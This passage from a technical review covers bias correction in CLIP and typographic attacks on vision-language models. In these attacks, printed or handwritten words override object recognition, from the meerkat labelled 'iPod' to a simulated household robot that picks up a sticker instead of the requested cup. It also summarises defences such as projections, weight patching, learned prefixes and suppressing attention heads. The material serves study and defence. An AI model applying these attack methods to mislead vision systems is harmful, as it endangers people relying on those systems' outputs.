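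An and colleagues tried to find the bias in individual features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each encoder's output and looked for features that were active for at least 90% of the examples from one group but not for those from other groups. They set the most active of these to zero, rebuilt the embedding and mixed it with the original. In the text encoder of a CLIP ViT-B/16, this lowered the gender MaxSkew for occupations from 0.335 to 0.162, roughly a change from a 70:30 split to 59:41. Bend-VLM, a 2024 method that adjusts each search separately, did better in the same test, with 0.102. An older method that removes a "gender direction" from caption embeddings made the bias slightly worse (0.374).

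The team's control experiment raises a doubt about the explanation. In the image encoder, gender MaxSkew was 0.139 after they removed the gender features and 0.141 after they removed random ones. Almost all of the improvement in gender skew must therefore have come from something other than removing gender features, perhaps from the detail lost when the autoencoder rebuilds the embedding. Removing the age and race features did have a specific effect, but it was modest at the recommended setting. Racial MaxSkew fell to 0.558 when they removed the race features, compared with 0.610 for random features. At 0.558, the most over-represented racial group would still appear about 1.7 times as often as it should.

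A stronger correction reduces accuracy. When An and colleagues used only the corrected image embedding instead of mixing it with the original, accuracy on ten easy ImageNet categories fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. At the recommended setting it was 97.5%, but the loss could be larger on harder tasks.

*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that aims to correct only the searches that need it. For every search, the system briefly retrains the encoder that processes it, rewarding good matches, and then restores the original weights. It also rewards a balanced set of results, but only if it estimates that the search is likely to be biased. The table compares this system with Zhang and colleagues' method and two others for a CLIP ViT-B/16. CLIP-clip deletes the parts of the embedding most closely related to gender or age, and Biased-prompts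 is the older method that removes a direction from caption embeddings. Biased-prompts needs no training pictures, while the other three used UTKFace, a set of faces, to learn what to correct. FACET is a different set of photographs, used to test whether the correction still works on new data.

| Method | Gender MaxSkew, UTKFace | Gender MaxSkew, FACET | Age MaxSkew, FACET | ImageNet accuracy after gender debiasing |
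|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.114 | 0.478 | 0.744 | 68.3% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.070 | 0.459 | 0.745 | 67.8% |
| Biased-prompts | 0.179 | 0.460 | 0.635 | 65.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.048 | 0.456 | 0.746 | 68.0% |
| Han and colleagues | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.742 | 70.4% |

Zhang and colleagues' method more than halved gender bias on UTKFace but hardly reduced it on FACET. A developer who tested it only on familiar data like UTKFace would have thought the problem mostly solved. Han and colleagues' method almost eliminated gender bias on both datasets but barely changed age bias on FACET.

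The method does well partly because it balances the top 1,024 matches for a search, which is almost the same set that MaxSkew measures (the top 1,000). It also uses a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, to assess the quality of matches, so the gain in ImageNet accuracy may come from the larger model rather than from fairer treatment of people.

Reducing one bias can increase another. Hamidieh and colleagues compared four models, including DebiasCLIP, which other researchers had corrected for gender bias. DebiasCLIP had the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias. Compared with OpenAI's CLIP, it associated "ambitious" and "rich" more strongly with white people, and "terrorist" more strongly with Middle Eastern men. However, DebiasCLIP also uses smaller image patches than the OpenAI model in the comparison, so the debiasing may not explain all of the difference.

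## Typographic attacks, where a written word overrides the object

Goh and colleagues printed the word "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, and CLIP assigned 95.5% confidence to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat". They call this a typographic attack, in which misleading text causes the model to classify an image by the text instead of the object. The attacker needs no access to the model and no technical skill.

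### Why a label can win

In the approximate formula for CLIP's score, a neuron that responds to both iPods and the printed word "iPod" adds to the sum in the same way whether the object or the word activated it, because the formula has no term for the source of the activation.

The formula also divides by the length of the activation vector. A written word activates additional neurons, which increases this length, so the score for "apple" can fall even if every apple neuron is as active as before.

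The temperature then turns a small lead in similarity into a confident answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of an apple has a similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of an apple" and 0.22 with "a photo of an iPod". At the usual scale of 100, CLIP reports "apple" with a probability of about 0.99. If a label that reads "iPod" is stuck on the apple and the similarities change to 0.24 for "apple" and 0.27 for "iPod", CLIP reports "iPod" with a probability of $1/(1+e^{-3})\approx0.95$. Neither similarity moved by more than 0.05, and the apple caption still matches the picture better than the iPod caption did before the label was added. The embedding can therefore still represent the object when CLIP gives a confident wrong answer.

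If word and object compete in this way, larger writing should have more effect. *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021) gives an example with a picture of a Model T car. The word "bike" in small letters made CLIP less certain of its answer but didn't change it, while "mountain bike" in larger letters changed it. The words differ as well as the sizes, so this is only suggestive.

As expected, a correct written label improves CLIP's accuracy. The blog post *Pixels still beat text* reports that CLIP correctly labelled 87.37% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a set with ten categories, and 100% when each picture had a handwritten sticker with the right category name. But a model that ignored the picture and read only the sticker would also score 100%, so this result can't show that CLIP combines evidence from the picture and the text.

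### The 2021 experiment

To measure how often such attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and printed a short text on each, in the same eight places and the same font. They used RN50x4 with linear probes trained on the image encoder's output. Before the attack, 74.2% of the answers were right. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the top answer to the target category.

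| Target category | Printed text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The team found three of these texts by looking at what neurons respond to. One neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign, and one that responds to waste containers also responds to "trash", "waste" and "garbage". The team found "shark" by trying short ImageNet category names and keeping those that worked.

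The "trash" result is good evidence for the shared-neuron explanation. A linear probe doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, and "trash" and "waste container" are spelled too differently for spelling to explain the match. The classifier learned from photographs which activations indicate a waste container, and the printed word produced enough of them. Some of those photographs may have shown bins with "trash" written on them, which would strengthen the link between the word and the class.

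The success rates are a poor guide to how often an arbitrary word would work, because the team chose texts that seemed likely to work or had already worked. One of these texts, the dollar signs, still failed on nearly two-thirds of the pictures.

### The comparison with the Stroop effect

Goh and colleagues compare these errors with the Stroop effect, in which people who see the word "red" printed in blue are slower to name the ink colour and make more mistakes. CLIP cannot take longer on harder images, and it made a great many errors when the team had it classify mismatched colour words by their ink colour.

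*Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which CLIP answered with the written colour for 81.1% of the images. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (2026), Teker, Xiao and colleagues printed each of ten colour words in ten ink colours, which gave 90 images where the word and the ink colour differed. They tested each image twice, once with captions about the word, such as "The text says red", and once with captions about the ink colour.

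| Model and images | Word identified | Ink colour identified |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 90 images | 97.8% | About 20% |
| SigLIP-2, 90 images | 100% | 5–6% |
| CLIP, 23,338 varied images | 99.5% | 15.9% |

When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters into nonsense words and left everything else unchanged, CLIP identified the ink colour correctly about 78% of the time. Most of the interference therefore comes from the word's meaning rather than from the presence of letters.

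The team also compared the embeddings of coloured patches, grey words and coloured words. Adding different words to coloured images pushed their embeddings apart more than adding different colours to words did. Moving an embedding along a word's direction reliably changed CLIP's answer, while moving it along a colour's direction had far less effect.

A written word probably has a smaller advantage over a solid object than over the ink color in a Stroop image, because the ink covers only the thin strokes of the letters, while an object such as an apple can fill much of a photograph.

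Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 models that answer questions about images, using Stroop tasks and photographs of objects with right or wrong labels. Accuracy consistently fell when the cues disagreed, but less for larger models. They suggest that size helps a model in the way that thinking time helps a person. The analogy is loose, since a person can slow down for a difficult picture while a model's size is the same for every picture, and larger models often differ in their training too.

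### Captions that mention the label

Part of the error may come from the list of captions. Neither "a photo of an apple" nor "a photo of an iPod" fully describes an apple with an "iPod" label. If the user adds "an apple with a label that says iPod", that caption may score highest, and the mistake seems to disappear. CLIP's answers depend heavily on the options. In OpenAI's test with faces, for example, adding the label "child" removed many of the offensive errors.

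However, a caption can score highest just because it mentions both words. If the longer caption has a similarity of 0.31, compared with the invented values of 0.24 for "apple" and 0.27 for "iPod", CLIP gives it a probability of about 98%. If a false caption with the roles reversed, "an iPod with a label that says apple", is added and has a similarity of 0.30, the true caption's probability falls to 72%. Without the reversed caption, the user couldn't tell whether CLIP had identified which thing was the object and which was the label.

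The Stroop results give another reason for doubt. Teker and colleagues' ink captions all mentioned text in the image, and one described the text's colour correctly, yet CLIP still chose a wrong caption for about four images in five. Mentioning the presence of text was clearly not enough, though captions that also named the printed word, such as "the word red in blue ink", might do better.

Longer captions are also of limited practical use, because the user would have to know in advance what the label says, and a classifier with a fixed list of categories, such as the one in the 2021 experiment, has no way to include the extra description.

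### Handwritten notes beside real objects

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested a more ordinary situation, with a single handwritten note beside an object. Nine people took 1,162 photographs with their phones, showing 660 kinds of object and 206 different words or phrases, from "knife" to "no left turn". The team then made a clean version of each photograph by covering the writing with the colour of the note, and a synthetic version by typing the word back in. The versions are otherwise the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from the writing.

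CLIP and similar models had to choose between the object's name and the name written on the note. Models that answer questions received the same two names as options (a) and (b). With two options, random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Clean | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP RN50 | 97.76% | 36.61% | 22.39% |
| OpenAI CLIP RN50x4 | 98.19% | 32.90% | 26.36% |
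| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.14% | 40.14% | 26.61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.22% | 81.40% | 75.45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% | 90.28% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% | 94.58% |

The three OpenAI CLIP models named the written word more often than the object. Across 99 CLIP-type models, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and typed words by 36. Accuracy fell further when the note bearing the word took up more of the picture, as expected if the word and the object act as competing evidence.

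These figures are too high for some uses because the test has only two options, and one is always the written word. An application that sorts pictures into kinds of fruit, for example, would have no category for "taxi".

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed words are a good substitute for handwriting in research. Their averages support this for the CLIP-type models with a clean accuracy above 90%. When a handwritten word fooled one of these models, the typed word did too in about 95% of cases. For the models that answer questions, the figure was only about 62%. Typed words give a fair idea of the question-answering models' overall accuracy but predict poorly which pictures will fool them.

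### How the training data changes the effect

The notes barely reduced the accuracy of some CLIP-type models. The clearest comparison is between models with the same design, ViT-B/16, trained on about a billion examples from CommonPool, a large collection of captioned web pictures. The models differed only in the filter used to select the pictures.

| Selection of training pairs | Clean | Handwritten word |
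|---|---|---|
| No filter | 98.02% | 88.72% |
| Captions related to ImageNet categories | 98.36% | 91.82% |
| Pictures related to ImageNet categories | 98.45% | 90.96% |
| Pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as good matches | 98.54% | 71.15% |

Filtering the training data with CLIP nearly tripled the accuracy lost to typographic attacks, from about 9 points to 27. As with LAION, the filter probably favours parrot captions, which repeat the text in an image and so train the model to read it. Westerhoff and colleagues likewise conclude that filtering with CLIP passes its weakness on to the new model.

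The amount of training also matters. Smaller ViT-B/32 models trained on 128 million CommonPool examples had clean accuracies between 88% and 91%, and the notes hardly affected them because the models could barely recognize written words. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that the ability to match written words appears only after about 200 million examples. Including these smaller models lowers the 26-point average, so that average understates the problem for fully trained models.

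Filtering the training data with CLIP can't explain why OpenAI's models did so badly, because OpenAI had no finished CLIP model when it selected the data for the first one. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 39.71% on images with handwritten words, compared with 69.16% for the same design trained on LAION-2B. OpenAI has not released its training data, so the cause remains unknown.

Design made a smaller difference. Among OpenAI's models, the vision transformers averaged 43.63% accuracy and the ResNets 35.76%. With some exceptions, transformers that cut the image into smaller patches were more vulnerable, perhaps because small patches make handwriting easier to read. The number of parameters was not clearly related to accuracy.

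### What a larger language model adds

Connecting the image encoder to a larger language model did seem to help. The LLaVA models in the test all use the same OpenAI encoder, a version of ViT-L/14 that scored only 33.85% by itself. LLaVA scored about 58% with language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 84.85% with one of 34 billion.

The encoder was the same, so its output must still have contained a good deal of information about the object. CLIP's single similarity score doesn't show this, but a language model can use the encoder's output to identify both the clock in the picture and the word "taxi" next to it.

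Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 34-billion-parameter version uses a different family of language model from the 13-billion one. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.01%, well below the largest LLaVA. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the 12-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 4-billion one (52.02% and 58.05%), though the 27-billion one reached 81.67%.

A more robust encoder did not solve the problem either. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a small LLaVA model with an encoder that scored 74.76% by itself. The finished model scored 45.48% with handwritten words, below the original's 54.69%, and also did worse on clean images. They tried this only once, with one small language model, so a more careful combination might work.

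Warning a model about typographic attacks has mixed effects. When Westerhoff and colleagues added a warning to the question, accuracy hardly changed. Teker and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL-7B for the ink colour of their conflicting words, and it was right for 60.0% of them, but for only 31.1% when a longer instruction also told it to ignore the written word. They suggest that mentioning the word may draw more attention to it. Other phrasings gave anything from 24% to 97%, so results from a single prompt are a poor measure of what such a model can do.

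### A household robot that picks up the label

A robot may act on a wrong answer before anyone can correct it. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested this risk in a simulated home. The robot must find a requested object, such as a cup, pick it up and carry it to a given place. CLIP compares the request with a cropped picture of each object the robot detects. If the similarity is above 0.28, the robot records that object as the target on a three-dimensional map.

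CLIP's scores separate the right object from others by a narrow margin. In runs without stickers, the right object scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker with the name of the requested object scores about as high as the object itself, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the sticker would also exclude the object.

Even without stickers, the robot completed the whole task in only 10 of 1,199 trials. In another 49, it failed only at the last step, putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu repeated these 59 trials with a sticker in view along the robot's route, and the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of them (67.8%). It took the sticker in 37 cases, and in the other three it took a knife standing in front of a partly hidden sticker.

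Once the robot had mislabeled an object, the wrong label stayed in its map. In several trials, the robot saw the sticker, explored elsewhere and then returned to pick up the object without checking the label again. In seven trials it delivered the wrong item. In the 19 unsuccessful attacks, the sticker's score never reached the threshold, usually because of the viewing angle or because something blocked the view.

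The 67.8% is not an estimate for household robots in general, because Iranmanesh and Liu placed the stickers where the robot would see them before the real object and added CLIP to the robot themselves. They say the robot's original detector is not vulnerable to written words. They chose this design to represent robots that do use CLIP. They also fooled one existing CLIP-based agent, which can navigate but not pick things up. The experiment is most useful for showing how one misreading can persist through every later step.

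### Tests of newer models

Newer models can still be misled on harder tests, although GPT-4o lost less than three points on the handwritten notes. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested four models on the SCAM photographs and two other sets. In SceneTAP, a language model plans misleading text that fits the scene. In the self-generated set, a vision-language model writes misleading text to suit each picture. The table shows how often the models still answered correctly.

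| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |

A model can therefore be nearly perfect when the notes carry unrelated words and still fail often when the text fits the picture and the question. Some of these questions are harder even without misleading text, so the attack doesn't explain all of the errors. In a sample from all three sets, two of the models averaged 88.92% on the clean pictures and 57.08% on the attacked ones.

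Lu and colleagues used the same sample to find out why the text lowers accuracy. Changing the text's appearance, for example by blurring, rotating or shrinking it, raised average accuracy only to 64.64%. Removing the text or changing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.57%, almost the level for clean pictures. In a further test, replacement text that was irrelevant to the question had little effect, whether or not it fitted the picture. The text's meaning caused most of the loss in accuracy, as with the nonsense words in the Stroop test.

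The models in that study are small or no longer new. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on a different kind of conflict, between two texts in the same place. Each of its 300 images combines one text in thin, sharp outlines with another in soft shading, for example "SORRY ROBOT" over "HAPPY HUMAN". Ten people and six models read the images. The models were two each from the GPT-5.6, Gemini and Claude families, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

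| Text and image size | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Outlined text, 512 × 512 pixels | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| Shaded text, 512 × 512 pixels | 96.3% | 0–1% |
| Outlined text, 64 × 64 pixels | 0% | 0% |
| Shaded text, 64 × 64 pixels | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

At full size, the models almost never read the shaded text completely, even when the prompt explained that there were two layers and how to look for the second. Given that explanation, some returned a second text, but it was usually wrong. Shrinking the image destroyed the thin outlines of the sharper letters on top, and the same models could then read the shaded text.

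This test shows that a person and a recent model can read different messages in the same picture, each with high accuracy. It tests only reading, in a single style of lettering, with no object to misidentify, so it doesn't show that these models would mistake an apple for an iPod. İncidelen and colleagues point out that stamps and watermarks on real documents also put one text on top of another.

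Neither study includes a GPT-6 model, so their results don't settle how often written words mislead the strongest models of late 2026.

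## Separating written words from visual content inside CLIP

When a written word misleads CLIP, the image embedding often still contains enough information to identify the object. Researchers have therefore tried to remove the word's influence without changing the rest of the embedding. Their methods range from multiplying the finished embedding by a matrix to switching off a few attention heads. These methods serve as defences, and their results are also evidence of how far CLIP processes writing separately from other visual content.

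### Projections that keep or discard spelling

Materzyńska and colleagues left CLIP's weights unchanged and trained a matrix $W$ that converts its 512-number embeddings into shorter ones. One version, "learn to spell", keeps information about letters and discards information about objects. The other, "forget to spell", does the opposite.

Each training example combines an ImageNet photograph and its typed label with a string of letters in three forms: typed, drawn on a blank background, and printed on a copy of the photograph. Half of the strings are English words and half are nonsense.

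Some pairs of these items have an object in common. They are the photograph and its label, the printed-on copy and the label, and the copy and the original photograph. Other pairs have a string in common: the drawn string and the typed one, the copy and the drawn string, and the copy and the typed string. "Forget to spell" pulls the object pairs together and pushes the string pairs apart by minimizing

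$$L_{\text{forget}}=\sum_{\text{object pairs}}\ell\;-\sum_{\text{string pairs}}\ell\;+\;\gamma\,\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert$$

where $\ell$ is CLIP's usual contrastive loss for one kind of pair. "Learn to spell" reverses the signs of the two sums. In their final versions, the team kept only one of the three terms that push pairs apart.

The last term is the orthogonality term. $W$ has one row for each number in the shorter embedding, and the term is zero when the rows all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. $W$ can then drop some directions of the embedding but cannot stretch or squash the ones it keeps. The term turned out to be essential, since "forget to spell" labelled 50.37% of ImageNet photographs correctly with $\gamma$ at 0.5 but only 12.89% with $\gamma$ at 0.

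The team tried lengths from 32 to 512 numbers for "learn to spell" and found that 64 worked best. For "forget to spell", they chose 256.

| Task | Original CLIP (512) | "Learn to spell" (64) | "Forget to spell" (256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label ImageNet photographs | 56.72% | 0.19% | 50.37% |
| Label ImageNet photographs with added text | 33.04% | 0.13% | 40.62% |
| Match images of real words to typed words | 76.27% | 91.89% | 1.39% |
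| Match images of nonsense strings to typed strings | 61.88% | 88.15% | 0.09% |

The 64-number embedding matches words better than the full one, presumably because it omits details that interfere, but it is almost useless for recognising objects.

The "forget to spell" projection raises accuracy by 7.6 points on photographs with added text but lowers it by 6.4 points on clean ones, so it would reduce total errors on this test only if more than about 46% of the pictures carried misleading text. The gain was much larger on 180 real photographs of objects with misleading notes, where accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%. That test was easier than ImageNet because it had only 20 objects and eight misleading words. But the team had trained the projection matrix only on computer-drawn text, so the result shows that it also works on handwriting.

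Removing more of the ability to read did not improve the defence. A version that only pulled object pairs together still matched 8.47% of real words, but it scored slightly higher on photographs with added text (41.39%) than the final version.

The two projections do not cleanly split CLIP's embedding into a part for reading and a part for objects. The team trained the two matrices separately, and the orthogonality term applies only to rows within the same matrix, so the 64 directions need not be at right angles to the 256.

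### Patched weights and a learned word

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, changed the model itself. Their method, PAINT, first trains CLIP further on pictures with wrong category names typed on them. This extra training can damage other abilities, so PAINT then mixes the new weights with the original ones:

$$\theta_{\text{patched}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{retrained}}$$

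The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen to give good results on both attacked and ordinary pictures. PAINT raised ViT-L/14's accuracy by 41 points on 110 photographs of objects with notes, and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. Larger models were easier to mislead but also easier to patch.

A year later, Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, left both encoders unchanged and altered the captions. They trained a single artificial word to place before the category name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [new word] dog". One part of the training loss rewards the right answer on pictures with misleading text. The other part keeps the answers on clean pictures close to what they were without the new word.

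Azuma and Matsui compared the three methods on a ViT-B/32:

| Method | Clean pictures | Pictures with typed words | Photographs with real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% |
| "Forget to spell" projection | 49.50% | 37.44% | 63.61% |
| PAINT | 59.63% | 49.93% | 55.00% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% |

PAINT did best on typed words, which resemble its training pictures, and worst of the three defences on real notes. The Defense-Prefix result is the most informative about CLIP because the method leaves the image embeddings unchanged. Its 18-point gain on real notes comes entirely from comparing the same embeddings with different captions, so the embeddings must already have contained the information about the object.

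### Finding the heads that read

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where in the network the written word enters, which none of these methods shows. They studied five OpenCLIP vision transformers, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG, using pictures from ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, with wrong category names typed on them. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the word.

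Accuracy on objects rose gradually from layer to layer, while accuracy on words stayed low through the early layers, then climbed steeply in the second half of the network and passed 99% at the end. Both accuracies usually rose after an attention stage and fell after an MLP, so the team focused on attention heads.

To find the heads responsible, they took 10,000 photographs with little or no writing and added text at the bottom, so that they knew which patches contained it. Let $A_{h,t}(x)$ be the attention that head $h$ gives from the class token to patch $t$ of picture $x$. The head's typographic attention score is

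$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A_{h,t}(x)}$$

The sums over $t$ exclude the class token's attention to itself. For example, if a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the class token, 0.4 to the text patches and 0.1 to all the other patches, the picture adds $0.4/0.5=0.8$ to the head's score.

In ViT-B, only a few heads scored far above the rest, all in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to rise only after the layers that contain these heads.

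A high score shows where a head attends but not whether it matters for the attack. Hufe and colleagues therefore tested the heads one by one, starting with the highest score. They switched off each candidate together with the heads already chosen for removal, and added it to that group only if accuracy on pictures with typed words improved. They stopped when accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 pictures would have fallen by a full point, or after ten unhelpful heads in a row. To switch off a head, they set its contribution to the class token to zero and left its contributions to the patch tokens unchanged.

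The procedure chose eight heads in ViT-B and between 24 and 29 in the larger models, at most about a tenth of the total. The table shows how accuracy changed across the five models. RTA-100 is Azuma and Matsui's set of 1,000 attack pictures, "Disentangling" is Materzyńska and colleagues' set of photographs, and the PAINT set is by Ilharco and colleagues.

| Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
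|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 with typed words | +16.7 to +22.1 |
| RTA-100 | +11.9 to +16.6 |
| Disentangling | +9.4 to +31.1 |
| PAINT | +14.6 to +21.8 |
| Clean ImageNet-100 | −0.7 to +0.6 |

The gains on real notes matter most, because the team chose the heads using typed words. The small loss on clean ImageNet-100 is less impressive, because the procedure stops before the loss on its training images reaches one point. Losses on two other sets of clean images were also mostly below one point, but ViT-L lost 1.7 points at identifying aircraft models.

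Defense-Prefix did better than Dyslexify for ViT-L on the Disentangling photographs, raising accuracy from 50.6% to 82.8%, while Dyslexify raised it only to 60.6%. Dyslexify did better on RTA-100 and the PAINT photographs.

Hufe and colleagues also tried switching off attention heads in WhyLesionCLIP, a model for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs. On one melanoma data set, adding typed labels to the pictures lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. With the heads switched off, accuracy was 81.4% on pictures with typed labels and 84.4% on pictures without them.

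### Shifting attention to the class token

Switching off a head is a crude test, because it removes everything the head does. Hufe and colleagues also varied the strength of the selected heads gradually. They set the attention that the class token gives to itself to a fixed value $\alpha$ and rescaled the attention to the patches so that the total remained 1:

$$A'_{\text{class}}=\alpha,\qquad A'_{t}=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_{t}}{\sum_{s}A_{s}}$$

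The head from the earlier example gives 0.4 of its attention to the text patches and 0.1 to the other patches. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 raises these shares to 0.8 and 0.2, setting it to 0.9 lowers them to 0.08 and 0.02, and setting it to 1 lowers both to 0.

Raising $\alpha$ weakened the attack, and lowering it strengthened the attack. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the formula and main text support the direction given here.) This is good evidence that these heads carry the misleading word to the class token. General damage to the model might explain why weakening the heads reduces the attack, but not why strengthening them increases it.

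The heads seem to make a similar adjustment by themselves. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B attends more to patches when a picture contains text, and more to the class token otherwise. When a random picture with added text is compared with a random original, this head attends more to the patches of the picture with added text about 89% of the time. Some of the originals also received a lot of attention on their patches, and the team found watermarks and copyright tags in them.

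### The cost to reading

Altering CLIP to ignore misleading text also makes it worse at reading useful text. Hufe and colleagues measured this with IIIT5K, a set of cropped pictures of words, by having CLIP choose the right word from a list. With the shorter of two lists, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for ViT-B and from 63.5% to 51.3% for ViT-H. Across all models and both lists, it fell by about 9 to 31 percentage points. The team recommends the altered models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading.

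A clean score on ImageNet-100 is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy other uses would lose. An application that sorts groceries would probably lose accuracy, since two jars may differ only in their labels.

Hufe and colleagues also tried a much simpler defence, using text-detection software to find writing in each picture and then blurring it. This beat Dyslexify on ImageNet-100 with typed words for every model, by 1.7 points for ViT-B and 10.8 for ViT-G, and changed accuracy on clean pictures by less than 0.3 points. However, the software has to run on every new picture, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once, and blurring reveals nothing about how CLIP works.

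Lu and colleagues point out that changing the picture has another advantage, since it can be done without the access to a model's weights or internal parts that PAINT and Dyslexify require, or the list of category names that Defense-Prefix requires. Their method, QuISE, works on closed models that answer open questions. It replaces influential text in the picture with words irrelevant to the question, and changes the original answer only if two differently edited versions of the picture lead to the same new answer.

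### Finding reading heads without labels

Attention scores show where a head takes information from but not what it takes. A head might attend to a sign but pass on only its colour. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* by examining each head's output.

A network called a sparse transcoder was trained for each attention layer in the last fifth of the model. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the whole attention layer adds to the residual stream instead of reproducing its input. Each attention head has its own dictionary of features, so no feature can mix information from two heads. Training requires only unlabelled images.

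Liu and colleagues then calculated two scores for each feature. The Clarity Score measures how alike the pictures are that activate the feature most. If $v_1,\dots,v_N$ are the CLIP embeddings of these pictures, it is their average similarity:

$$\text{Clarity}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

A feature for ducks has a high score because it responds to pictures that look similar, while a feature for writing has a low score because it responds to book covers, product labels and watermarked photographs, which have little in common besides text.

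The normalized Text Attribution Score measures how much of a feature's activation depends on patches with writing. The team adds text to a picture at a known place. For patch $j$, let $a_j$ be the head's attention and $g_j$ how well the information from that patch matches the feature. The attention-weighted average of the matches is $b=\sum_j a_jg_j$, and the patch's attribution is

$$r_j=a_j\,(g_j-b)$$

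This is the rate at which the feature's activation would rise if the head's unscaled attention score for the patch increased. The team sets negative values to zero and averages the rest over the text patches, which gives $R_{\text{text}}$, and over the other patches, which gives $R_{\text{other}}$. The final score runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{nTAS}=\frac{R_{\text{text}}}{R_{\text{text}}+R_{\text{other}}}$$

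Here is an example with three patches and invented numbers, leaving out the class token. The average match is $b=0.2\times6+0.5\times1+0.3\times1=2$.

| Patch | Attention | Match | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed word | 0.2 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Dog's face | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Grass | 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |

The printed word receives the least attention but is the only patch that supports the feature, so this head's score is 1. A score based on attention alone would have been 0.2.

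A head's score is the average over its features. Liu and colleagues marked a head as a reading head if its Clarity Score was more than one standard deviation below the average for its layer. They tuned the threshold for the Text Attribution Score on a small set of labelled pictures with added text, so only the Clarity Score works without labels.

They suppressed the selected heads using Hufe and colleagues' formula with $\alpha$ set to 1. The table shows average accuracy over five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. "Varied text" is a new set of ImageNet-100 pictures to which an image generator added neon signs, speech balloons, billboards and other writing.

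| Method | Disentangling | RTA-100 | PAINT | Varied text | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 45.6% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 67.8% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 63.7% | 66.1% | 70.9% | 71.4% | 81.3% |
| Clarity Score | 82.4% | 69.9% | 70.9% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| Text Attribution Score | 75.8% | 70.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% | 81.1% |

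The Clarity Score version nearly doubled accuracy on the Disentangling photographs and lost one point on clean pictures. Its lead over Dyslexify is less certain, because Liu and colleagues ran Dyslexify themselves. Hufe and colleagues' published Dyslexify results, which used more data, average 70.7% on Disentangling and 72.2% on PAINT, and the PAINT figure is higher than anything in the table. The Disentangling and PAINT sets are also small, with fewer than 200 photographs each.

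For comparison, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late heads for each model, each as large as the set chosen using the Clarity Score. On average, suppressing a random set changed accuracy on pictures with text by −5.1 to +7.9 points and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 4 to 12 points. Some random sets helped a good deal, but the set chosen using the Clarity Score beat the best of the 20 for every model. The margin was only 0.2 points for ViT-bigG/14.

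Further tests show that the heads respond to the appearance of writing, whether or not it is readable. When scrambled characters replaced real words, the Text Attribution Score ranked the heads of ViT-B/16 in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98). For ViT-H/14, the correlation was 0.79. In ViT-B/16, even a blank border in place of the text gave a partly similar ranking, so some of its apparent text heads may respond to borders in general.

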